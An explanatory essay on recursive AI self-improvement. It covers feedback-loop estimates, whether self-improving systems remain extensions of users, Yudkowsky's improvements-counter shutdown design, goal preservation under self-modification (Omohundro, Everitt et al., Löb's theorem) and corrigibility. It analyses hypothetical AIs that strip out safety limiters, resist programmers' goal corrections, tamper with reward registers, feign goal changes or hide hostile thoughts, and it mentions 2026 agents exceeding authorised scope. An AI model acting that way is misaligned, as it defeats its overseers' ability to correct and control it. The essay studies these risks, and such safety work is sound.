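OpenAI's figures are similar. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces a chart of the company's daily AI spending per researcher. The median rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. This spending shows that OpenAI expects AI to be useful, but it doesn't show what the company gets for the money.

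Estimates of AI's effect on productivity also rely on self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. They find the sizes of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tried a more direct test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimates that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models continue from the 78th record, with a budget of up to $10,000. They contributed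 only a little, though people had already found the easy improvements by then.

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most explicit estimate of the loop's strength. They ask whether AI could sustain a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their model, this happens when:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

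Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of given ability takes half as much computing power. The return to research is the growth rate of this efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and take the last factor to be 6.5. The middle factor, the proportion by which one more point on the index raises research productivity, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

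Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, seven points nearly triple it, which is what the next tripling of efficiency requires to arrive on schedule. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has actually added 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, based partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research productivity, and the loop's strength is only about 0.6.

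Below 1, efficiency still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year unless people and computing power make up the difference, as they have so far. This threshold is also stricter than r = 1 in the table. A loop with a constant r of 1.2 settles into steady percentage growth, but self-sustaining acceleration requires the percentage itself to rise.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop is already past it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than assumed in the model, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note published by METR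 (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would reduce the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it free would reduce the total to $50 million. Training would then be at most twice as efficient as before, and further progress would depend on the process that AI couldn't improve.

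## Why a self-improving system is not simply an extension of its user

People often describe computers as extensions of their users. Steve Jobs called the personal computer a "bicycle of the mind", and *Build Your Exoskeleton*, an online essay about AI assistants, compares a large organisation to an exoskeleton that amplifies the decisions of the person in charge. If a seed AI were an extension in this sense, its users would simply get more of what they already wanted. Whether it is such an extension depends largely on how choices are made when it redesigns itself.

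### What makes a machine an extension

Suppose a warehouse worker wears a powered exoskeleton, a frame with motors that add force to the wearer's movements. It makes sense to treat the suit as part of the worker for four reasons, which apply equally to a pocket calculator:

- The user supplies the purpose of each act. The worker decides to lift a crate, and the suit only adds force.
- Its function stays the same between uses.
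- The version in use is the version that somebody tested.
- It stops when the user sets it down.

This is a working description rather than a standard definition, but it helps show what self-improvement changes. Once a suit has improved itself, it works differently, so its function can't stay the same. The version in use is also no longer the one that was tested, unless someone repeats the tests after every change or freezes the software before handing over the suit.

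The other two conditions can remain true. The worker may still decide which crate to lift, and the off switch may still work. A suit that modified itself for ten minutes a week, with an engineer watching and the old version saved, would be much like any other suit.

When a system redesigns itself, there may be nobody who chose the change and can explain it. Ordinary software also changes between uses. A phone may update an app overnight in a way its owner hates, but people at the company chose that change and can usually explain it.

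### The argument from design choices

The case against treating a self-improving system as an extension of its user has four steps:

1. Redesigning a system involves many choices that the user's instructions leave open.
2. The user doesn't make most of these choices, or follow them as they happen.
3. Something has to settle them, and in a system that judges its own changes, that is mainly its criterion.
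4. The result therefore depends on the criterion in the system, and not only on what the user intended.

Suppose the exoskeleton can rewrite the software that controls its motors. The worker wants lifting to be easier, and the engineers have turned this into a criterion of moving more crates per hour with less power. The software has to determine how stiff the knees should be, how much to rely on each sensor, and how early the motors should start.

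After a few weeks of changes, the motors start slightly before the worker moves, because predicting the next movement saves time. They also resist slow or unusual movements, because those waste power. The suit has improved by its own criterion, but a worker who wants to put a crate down gently now has to push against the motors.

Even a small redesign involves choices that the worker's request doesn't settle. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow 2²⁰ designs, or just over a million. If the request rules out 999 in every 1,000, more than a thousand designs remain, and the worker has given no reason to prefer any of them. If two of those designs score equally on the system's criterion, the system may keep whichever it found first, so some features of the result may serve nobody's purpose.

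As stated, though, the argument also applies to a compiler, which is plainly a tool. A compiler makes thousands of choices about where to store each number and in what order to run instructions. It makes them by its own internal rules, and programmers keep track of hardly any of them, so all four steps of the argument apply. A compiler differs from a self-improving system because, whatever a correct compiler chooses, the finished program must still do what the source code specifies. Its choices affect speed and size, but little else that the programmer cares about.

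So the argument also needs the premise that the open choices affect something the user cares about but the criterion doesn't measure. In the exoskeleton example, this was gentleness. The premise is false for many narrow systems, such as the library program that replaced its search routine. It is much more plausible for a system with general abilities, because people find it hard to write down everything they want from such a system.

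Repeated changes make the problem worse. Suppose that one accepted change in a hundred goes against the user's wishes in a way that the tests miss. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 7 per cent after seven changes and 63 per cent after a hundred. In a recursive system they may not be independent, since a bad change to the code that tests changes could let many more bad ones through.

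### Yudkowsky's case for minds over tools

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave a simpler argument that a mature AI of this kind would not be a tool. A toaster oven doesn't know what it is or that it is supposed to make toast, so it will set fire to bread as readily as toast it. An AI with full access to its own source code could know what it was for, and find and remove its programmers' mistaken assumptions.

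To be more than an extension of its user, an AI seems to need the ability to change itself as well as self-knowledge to guide the changes. A satellite navigation system could store an accurate account of its own purpose and still only give directions.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that a seed AI will undo a programmer's harmful changes to its design. If someone replaces its fast sorting routine with a slow one, the AI will switch it back once it notices. If someone deletes the routine, the AI will write another, provided the loss hasn't crippled it. A programmer who adds a good feature has therefore only invented it a little earlier than the AI would have.

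An exoskeleton does nothing like this. If an engineer takes out a motor, the motor stays out.

The sorting example is harmless because the programmer and the AI both benefit from speed. But suppose the engineer adds a limiter to the exoskeleton's software to slow the suit down near other people. If the software evaluates changes only by crates and power, the limiter counts as a slowdown, just like a slow sorting routine, and the software will remove it. To keep the limiter, the engineer must either include its purpose in the criterion or put the limiter somewhere the software can't modify it.

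Yudkowsky distrusted restrictions that the system had no reason of its own to keep. They might work on a young AI, but he thought a mature one would eventually find and correct them. The programmers would then need more restrictions to protect the first ones, and still more to protect those, until every gain in intelligence was a cause for alarm. He advised them to "build minds, not tools". The outcome then depends on whether good goals survive self-modification.

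Yudkowsky intended the AI to be independent. He wanted it to behave well even if its programmers had been wrong about what good behaviour was, and to give their requests no more weight than anyone else's. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) had already described a seed AI that would enhance itself until it "can decide what to do next". Such a system isn't an extension of its user, though it needn't be hostile.

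Yudkowsky later called everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete", so these texts are a poor guide to his current views. But the sorting example doesn't depend on the rest of the 2001 theory, since it requires only a system that can recognise a worse routine and replace it.

### Is "tool" just a word for how people use something?

One could object that nothing is a tool in itself. A stone becomes a hammer when somebody uses it to drive in a tent peg. On this view, a seed AI that a company uses to design turbines is the company's tool, however it works inside.

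This is a reasonable definition of "tool", and a seed AI can meet it. However, people use many things as tools that are not extensions of themselves. A horse, for example, carries its rider and may still bolt when startled. The rider copes by knowing about horses in general and this one in particular, but a self-improving system may have changed considerably since its user last got to know it.

*Build Your Exoskeleton* shows how loosely people apply the idea of an exoskeleton. An American president becomes responsible for more than 4,000 political appointments and an organisation of over four million employees and soldiers. The essay treats this hierarchy as something like an exoskeleton for the president's decisions, while granting that almost all of it can operate independently of the person in power. The hierarchy therefore lacks one of the main features of an exoskeleton, which is dependence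 on its wearer.

Calling a seed AI a tool therefore means that someone is using it for a purpose, but the results may not follow that purpose closely.

### Engelbart and the tools that improved tools

Douglas Engelbart's team deliberately used its tools to make better tools, and its members remained in charge. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that would improve a set of tools, use the improved versions to improve them again, and continue until it could more or less take over the world. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Engelbart as UberTool?* that Engelbart had come closest to trying this of anyone he knew of.

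Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that spent years doing so. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the results, which included hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Hanson thought these were almost ideal conditions for a takeoff, since the team had an early start on a very powerful technology and understood how its tools could improve one another.

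Engelbart's work did not lead to a takeoff. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

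Hanson's argument was about sudden takeovers, not about whether Engelbart controlled his tools. But the example shows that an improvement loop can run for years without the tools becoming independent of their users.

The argument from design choices allows for this, because its second step did not hold for Engelbart's team. People decided what to change and understood why. The mouse helped them work, but it did not propose better designs or judge whether they were worth building. The example does rule out the cruder claim that any tool used to improve itself must escape its user's control.

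In the discussion of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky pointed to "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource or changes the competitor's own structure. He thought this and related factors explained why human brains, but not Engelbart, had taken over the world. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and that he saw no greater cumulative advantage for AIs than for human teams with tools.

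Hanson may well be right about how far ahead a project would get. But users' control over the system depends more on who chooses the changes, and they could stop understanding it even if it improved slowly.

Today's AI companies are somewhere between Engelbart's laboratory and a seed AI. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Engelbart's experience is a fairly good guide to the work that people still lead, but a worse guide to the work that AI leads, especially if the supervisors see only the results.

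### Could a person approve every change?

The user could also insist on approving each change before the system installs it, so that the version in use is again the one that was tested.

This objection is strong at the scale of present experiments. One engineer could have carefully read all seven changes that Weco AI's AIDE² accepted in its eight-day run, and probably most of the rejected ones too.

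Reviewing a system's changes to itself gets harder as the changes multiply. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a primitive self-improving program that makes 1,000 improvements on an average day, including small ones such as adjusting a setting. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need almost 17 hours to review a day's work. The engineer would also have to watch for changes that are harmless alone but harmful together. Seven changes form a manageable 21 pairs, but 1,000 changes form 499,500.

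Approving updates also gives the user less influence than it might seem. The exoskeleton's engineer can reject an update that makes the motors start too early, but can't approve a gentler design if the system never proposes one. The criterion still determines much of what the engineer sees, especially if the system discards low-scoring candidates first. If the system also writes the summaries and runs the tests, the engineer may be approving a change based only on the system's account of it.

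Human approval largely answers the argument when changes are few and easy to understand, because the user follows the redesign. But if the changes are numerous or obscure, the user may keep approving them without the understanding that made approval useful.

### Self-improvement is not agency

A system can also stop being an extension of its user without improving itself, because an agent may do something its user never wanted even if its code stays the same. In 2026, several AI agents exceeded the scope people had authorised for them, and none of them was a seed AI.

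Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* makes a similar complaint about present-day assistants. A cyclist is completely in control of the bicycle, but it can be unclear who is steering an interactive AI agent. This complaint would apply even if nobody ever built a self-improving system.

The two properties can therefore occur separately:

| | Leaves action in the outside world to people | Acts in the outside world itself |
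|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't improve itself** | A calculator or a route planner | A coding agent with a fixed model and scaffold |
| **Improves itself** | A planner that rewrites its own planning code but only displays its plans | A mature seed AI that carries out its own plans |

Discussions of tool AI tend to run these together. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea and, according to the reference entry *Tool AI*, gave Google Maps as an example because it displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* sets a planner that doesn't modify itself against an agent that acts in the world. That comparison moves from the top left of the table to the right-hand column, and it leaves the bottom left out. (His point was that both kinds of system call for the same engineering skills.)

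A planner that updates itself is already an agent in a small way, because installing a change is an action, even if it affects only the system's own code. A strict tool AI would have to leave every installation to a person. It could still contribute to an improvement loop, but the person would complete each cycle.

The dangers in the two rows also differ. An engineer can test a fixed coding agent, find that it deletes files it shouldn't, and restrict its access. The test results stay useful because the agent doesn't change. The self-improving planner poses less immediate danger because someone reads each plan before acting on it, but the way it plans may change after that person has learned which plans to trust. A mature seed AI would combine both problems, since it could cause harm directly and its behavior could change after testing.

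### Planning for a system that won't stay as tested

A manufacturer can test one model of exoskeleton thoroughly and then sell thousands of copies. A seed AI modifies itself, so the version that was tested might soon be replaced. Yudkowsky therefore wanted its designers to build in a very large safety margin, as with the bridge in his earlier comparison.

Designers of a self-improving AI should assume, for example, that it will change its architecture quickly and without human input, and that its benevolence has to survive drastic changes in its intelligence and view of the world. They should assume that it could hide hostile thoughts if it had any, and that its programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors. They also shouldn't count on being able to shut down a first version that goes wrong.

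Yudkowsky defended these assumptions partly by pointing to the stakes. By simple arithmetic, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI that affects billions of people matters as much as the certainty of a traffic-control AI that affects a few million. He didn't fully accept that arithmetic, and he granted that designers can make their assumptions so pessimistic that the problem becomes impossible to solve. They still need some way to decide which precautions are worth taking.

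One of his precautions, which he called "controlled ascent", would take little effort. It means slowing the system down when it improves itself faster than humans can guide it. For a primitive system, the main component is an improvements counter, ordinary code that adds one whenever the system improves a rule, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery.

In the simplest version, if the program makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, fifty times the normal rate, it alerts its programmers, saves its state and shuts down. It checks the count after every improvement because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour.

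Yudkowsky preferred to count improvements that the programmers hadn't yet validated. They could reset the count by confirming that they had been watching and that everything still looked all right. He suggested a graded response:

- At 10,000 unvalidated improvements, the system sends the programmers an early alert.
- At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself but keeps running.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

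The gap between the last two allows for automatic learning. At the normal rate, the programmers could take a two-week holiday and come back to about 14,000 unvalidated improvements, which would trigger the alert but not the slowdown. At 10,000 improvements an hour, the system would stop improving itself after five hours unless someone validated its progress.

The counter partly restores one of the exoskeleton's four conditions, because it limits how far the version in use can drift from the last one people checked. But the check could be superficial. A programmer who validates several thousand improvements with one command has confirmed that the system seems to behave normally, without reviewing the changes.

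The counter also measures the quantity of improvements and not their quality, so a system might become generally intelligent through a few very large improvements, long before the total reached 50,000. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and still thought the counter would provide 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort. Those figures look like a rule of thumb rather than an estimate, but the counter would take so little effort that it could be worthwhile even if they were far too optimistic.

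A more capable system might delete the counter, perhaps because it mistook the unexplained code for a bug. Yudkowsky proposed making slowing down one of the system's own goals. Further growth, which might normally have a value of +1,000 to the system, would drop to −100 at the first limit and −10,000 at the second. For systems of intermediate ability, he would add an emergency shutdown in ordinary code at 51,050, in case the goals failed. The design resembles the exoskeleton's limiter, but with the limiter's purpose included in the criterion, and it works only as long as the system keeps the goal of slowing down.

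Yudkowsky wanted a counter in every recursively self-improving program, however primitive. He thought that even Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk when he first switched on Eurisko, because nobody then knew that such a program would run out of improvements. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk from Eurisko.

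The comparison is strained, since Eurisko needed regular help from Lenat to keep producing good ideas. Yudkowsky's underlying point is more persuasive. How soon a system can take off depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting itself, and neither is tied to how much safety work its developers have finished.

This is also a good reason for a safety framework (a developer's policy on dangerous capabilities) to have a separate threshold for automated AI research. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack covers one danger from one version. A system that can do AI research may soon produce a version that none of the earlier results apply to, so its developer may need to test more often even if the current version seems harmless.

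According to the Institute for Security and Technology, some developers' frameworks treat automated AI research separately, but there is no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring or a pause in development. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* therefore aims to work out thresholds and responses with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to develop through many compounding changes to models, tools and the software that connects them, rather than in a single breakthrough.

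If so, a threshold based on one dramatic event could easily come too late. An improvements counter would suit gradual change better, but a modern laboratory would first have to decide what to count as an improvement. A new prompt, a retrained model and a faster chip could each count as one, although their effects might differ enormously.

The timing of tests is easier to fix. A developer that tests its model every three months can rely on the results if the model stays the same between tests. If the system changes itself every week, the version in use may be a dozen changes away from the last one tested. The developer would need to schedule tests by the number and size of the changes instead of by the calendar.

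## How goals survive self-modification, or fail to

Developers who can't test every version of a self-improving system would at least like its goal to stay the same across versions. There is a simple argument that a capable enough system would keep its goal unchanged without their help, but the argument applies equally to a goal that the developers got wrong.

### Why a system would keep its goal

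The best-known statement of the argument is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008). Omohundro argued that almost any advanced goal-seeking system will tend to protect its utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

Suppose a system is considering two possible successors and rates its options by its present goal:

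| Option | Value by the present goal |
|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 100 |
| A more able successor with the same goal | 150 |
| A more able successor with a different goal | 20 |

The present system picks the successor that shares its goal. The other successor might rate its own future at 500 by its own goal, but that rating doesn't affect the choice, because the present system chooses by the goal it has now.

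Often the system won't know which successor a rewrite would produce. If the chance of ending up with the different goal is p, the rewrite is worth:

150(1 − p) + 20p = 150 − 130p

Rewriting itself is worth more to the system than the 100 it gets by staying unchanged, as long as p, the chance of a bad successor, is below about 38 per cent. A system that protects its goal may therefore still gamble with it. At p = 20 per cent, the gamble is worth 124. If the system could find out beforehand which successor it would get, and stay unchanged if it was the bad one, the option to rewrite would be worth 140, so it should be willing to give up as much as 16 to examine the rewrite first.

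In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from the previous year, Omohundro also expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He thought they would write out any goals their builders had left implicit, so that later versions could keep to them. Otherwise, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might give a system that loved books the goal of burning them.

Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. A system's goal might concern its own stored utility function, in which case rewriting that function could be the best way to achieve the goal. To save storage, a system might delete parts of a very large utility function that it expected never to use. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it, because a credible threat of retaliation deters attacks. Yudkowsky had noted a related case in *Creating Friendly AI*. If someone threatens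 to destroy a system unless it changes its goal, changing it may be rational, though pretending to change it would be better still.

The argument also assumes that the system has a consistent goal to preserve. Omohundro's example of inconsistency is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so could drive in circles forever. He expected a self-improving system to remove such inconsistencies because they waste resources. But dropping any one of the three preferences breaks the circle, and each choice leaves a different favourite city, so a system that removes the inconsistency is partly choosing new goals.

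A system with a consistent goal will protect that goal whether or not it is a good one. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI with three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers decide to remove G3. Judging by its current goals, the AI will prefer a future self that pursues all three to one that pursues only G1 and G2. It therefore stops the programmers, even if G3 was a typing error.

### Three ways to judge the future

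Whether Omohundro's argument holds depends on how the system evaluates its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an ordinary action, and the utility function it will use from the next step on. It tries to maximise a sum of this form:

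E[ u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + … ]

The histories h₁, h₂ and so on record everything that has happened up to each step, and u scores each history between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less, and E is the expected value. The three agents differ in the utility function they use in place of u and in how they predict their own later actions.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent's reward averages 0.5 a move while it tries to win but would average 0.1 if it stopped trying.

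| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of using the bug | Value of not using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for how its changed self will act | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because every later position will then get a perfect score. In the worst case, its only goal is then to survive and keep receiving those scores, and it could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent rates the two options equally, so it may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it predicts that it would play badly after the change.

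Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that modifies itself will go on acting as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion, but only for agents that modify themselves solely when they expect a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

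The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent starts out choosing the best possible action by its present utility function, with no limits on its computing power.
- It knows what each modification would do.
- Nobody else changes its utility function.
- Modifications matter only through the actions they lead to. The agent doesn't value them for their own sake, and the outside world doesn't respond to them directly.

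The last assumption excludes Omohundro's vengeful system, whose new utility function works by frightening others before it leads to any action. No real system comes close to meeting the first two assumptions. Everitt and colleagues also call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since they define the agent as maximising that function. The paper is more useful for showing how easily a designer could build one of the other two kinds of agent.

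Even a realistic agent might hack the chess program to report wins that never happened, because the theorem protects only the utility function, not the information fed into it. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal as what people want to happen in the world. Telling a chess robot to win games, rather than to maximise the number in its register of wins, removes its reason to edit the register.

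Keeping the original function can also be harmful. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in it. If the designers planned for the function to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring unfamiliar options, since exploration usually gives worse results in the short run.

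### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The realistic agent knows what its modifications will do. An actual system would have to find out, and the most demanding way to do that is to require proof, as the Gödel machine does.

Researchers call the problem "tiling" because each version of an agent should pass on certain properties to the next, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as how the original agent can trust its successors to keep similar goals.

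Suppose a system reasons in a formal system T and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that will follow the same rule and also use T. The original would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

This seems hard to fault, but T can't prove the second step. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any system at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic:

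If T ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then T ⊢ X

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Prov(X) means that T has a proof of X. T can therefore prove "if T has a proof of X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. For example, if T could prove that any proof it had of 0 = 1 was reliable, it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove that all its proofs are reliable.

The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then X". If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and these together give a proof of X. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that if S is provable, X is provable. Suppose T also proves that if X is provable, X is true. Then T proves that if S is provable, X is true. That is what S states, so T proves S and therefore, by the first step, proves X.

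The original system could still approve its successor by checking in advance everything the successor might do. This largely defeats the purpose, since a more able successor is valuable because it will think of things the original didn't. The difficulty would arise even if the successor were no cleverer. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a rewrite can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses.

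One partial remedy is to give the successor a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation must then reason in a weaker system than its parent, even though self-improvement is meant to produce better minds. If the first version starts with ten such levels to spare, none are left after ten handovers.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original would then need to approve only particular conclusions, rather than trust every judgement the successor makes. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. The restriction seems workable, but it leaves part of the original permanently in charge, and that part may eventually limit the rest.

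Another approach is to change the logic the agent reasons with. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. The inconsistency comes from principles that seem harmless, such as that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem. They may be good models of a reflective agent, but a developer would still need a way to connect them to a successor's code.

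Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem also doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) with results, which they describe as mathematical sketches, for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

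The simplest of these agents chooses its whole plan at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's success depends on its behaviour and not on how its code works. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, because this agent settles everything in advance, it never has to trust its later self.

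A more realistic agent chooses each action when the time comes, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and that of pressing green is $2. It may therefore press red twice and get $5 instead of $10. The agent would then have a good reason to rewrite itself to plan both choices together.

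Demski and colleagues prove that this second agent won't prefer to modify itself, but at first they have to assume that it never falls into such a trap. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then look for weaker ones.

Most engineers would probably reply that a system can test its successors instead, as most of those built so far do. They would be right that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out testing, but testing replaces a logical problem with a statistical one. If a system is to make 1,000 changes with a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goal throughout, each change can carry a risk of only about one in 100,000. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials of each change without a single failure. Proof therefore remains attractive for the few parts of a system where one mistake could be permanent.

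### Goals that are open to correction

Omohundro and Everitt's group both assume that the system's goal is already in its final form. Yudkowsky proposed a different arrangement in *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that an AI with good goals would reject a harmful rewrite of them, for much the same reason Omohundro later gave. But he also listed preserving an AI's current final goals among the tendencies designers should avoid, because this would also preserve mistakes in those goals.

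Eurisko had already shown that a goal system needs protection. After Lenat caught a heuristic crediting itself with other rules' discoveries, he stopped the rest of the program from modifying a small part of the code. (Another heuristic concluded that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but it was itself deleted early on.) Yudkowsky accepted such a ban for a young AI, but wanted the AI's own judgement to replace it as the AI got better at predicting the effects of a change.

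His main proposal, "external reference semantics", concerns what the AI takes its goal to be. He compared three versions:

- *Satisfy whatever is stored under the heading "Friendliness".* The AI can replace the stored content with something easier.
- *Satisfy this particular description of Friendliness.* The AI won't cheat in that way, but it will defend the description against its programmers' improvements.
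- *Achieve real Friendliness, of which this description is the best current estimate.* The AI can treat a correction as information about what it was trying to do all along.

In the third version, the AI treats what the programmers say as evidence. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 90 per cent chance of being Friendly. It also believes that programmers object to 90 per cent of unFriendly plans and to only one in 10,000 Friendly ones. If they object, the chance that the plan is unFriendly rises from 10 to 99.9 per cent. If they say nothing, the chance that it is Friendly rises to about 95 per cent with Yudkowsky's figures, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad plan.

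Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to ask before it acts. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is told to love its "mommy and daddy" and concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of its programmer. The AI reasons that a few seconds' delay matters little compared with a terrible mistake, so it checks with the programmer, who is appalled by the idea.

Suppose the right action is worth 100, the wrong one is worth −100, and asking always reveals the right action but subtracts 1 from the payoff. An AI that is 90 per cent sure can expect 80 from acting at once and 99 from asking, so it asks. Once it is more than 99.5 per cent sure, acting at once is worth more. The AI therefore stays open to correction only while it is uncertain enough, and if it became confident too early, it would stop asking while it still needed correction.

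This arrangement fits the result for realistic agents better than it may seem. The estimate changes, but the goal of achieving real Friendliness stays the same, so an agent that protects its goal should also protect its ability to learn. Everitt and colleagues warn about a different kind of learning agent, whose utility function itself changes as it learns.

A lot then depends on whether "real Friendliness" refers to the right thing. In another of Yudkowsky's imagined conversations, the AI decides that its true goal is to make the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire the programmer's brain. Yudkowsky warned that unless an AI's goals were defined very carefully, they would turn into stand-ins for whatever signals can adjust them.

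The AI also needs a reason to trust its programmers, and at first its only reason may be that they told it to. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular but thought it harmless as long as the programmers were reliable. He didn't think any code could enforce absolute trust. If a mature AI concluded there was a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers were deceiving themselves, it would never take their word as more than 99.8 per cent certain. A deliberate lie about something basic could be much worse, because the AI might then doubt nearly everything they had taught it. He therefore advised programmers never to overstate their confidence, even to make a safety rule sound stronger.

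He wanted safeguards to rest on the AI's agreement as well. A Friendly AI asked to assess a new, untested AI would presumably recommend precautions, so it should recommend the same ones for itself. For example, it might agree to keep a readable record of its thoughts in storage that it couldn't alter. If its goals later went wrong and it decided to hide them, that decision would be on record before it could act on it. This works only if the AI still has good goals when it agrees.

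### The objection to fixing goals at all

Cortese (2014) argues in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that developers shouldn't try to give a seed AI permanent goals, even if they could. Cortese mainly criticizes "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for an AI that works out what humanity would want if people were smarter and more inclined to agree. The AI's top-level goal would survive every rewrite.

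Cortese thinks it is unethical to build anything that decides humanity's fate, even benevolently, because people value determining their own lives. Cortese also makes a more unusual objection on the AI's behalf, arguing that any intelligent agent able to modify itself longs for self-determination too. In Cortese's view, programming such an agent with fixed values wrongs it, and it should be free to form its own ethics.

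The second objection assumes that a seed AI would have this longing, which is doubtful. Cortese grants that an AI need not fear death, since evolution hasn't given it that fear, and the same reasoning applies to a desire for autonomy. Developers also seem unable to avoid choosing, because a system needs some criterion to make its first change, and whatever criterion it starts with will influence the values it later forms.

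Cortese's alternative is to keep people and the AI roughly equal in intelligence. Before each incremental improvement, the AI would devise a test to compare itself with humans, then find a way to raise human intelligence to its own level, perhaps with brain implants or by gradually replacing the brain with software. No agent would ever be far ahead of the others, so none could easily dominate them.

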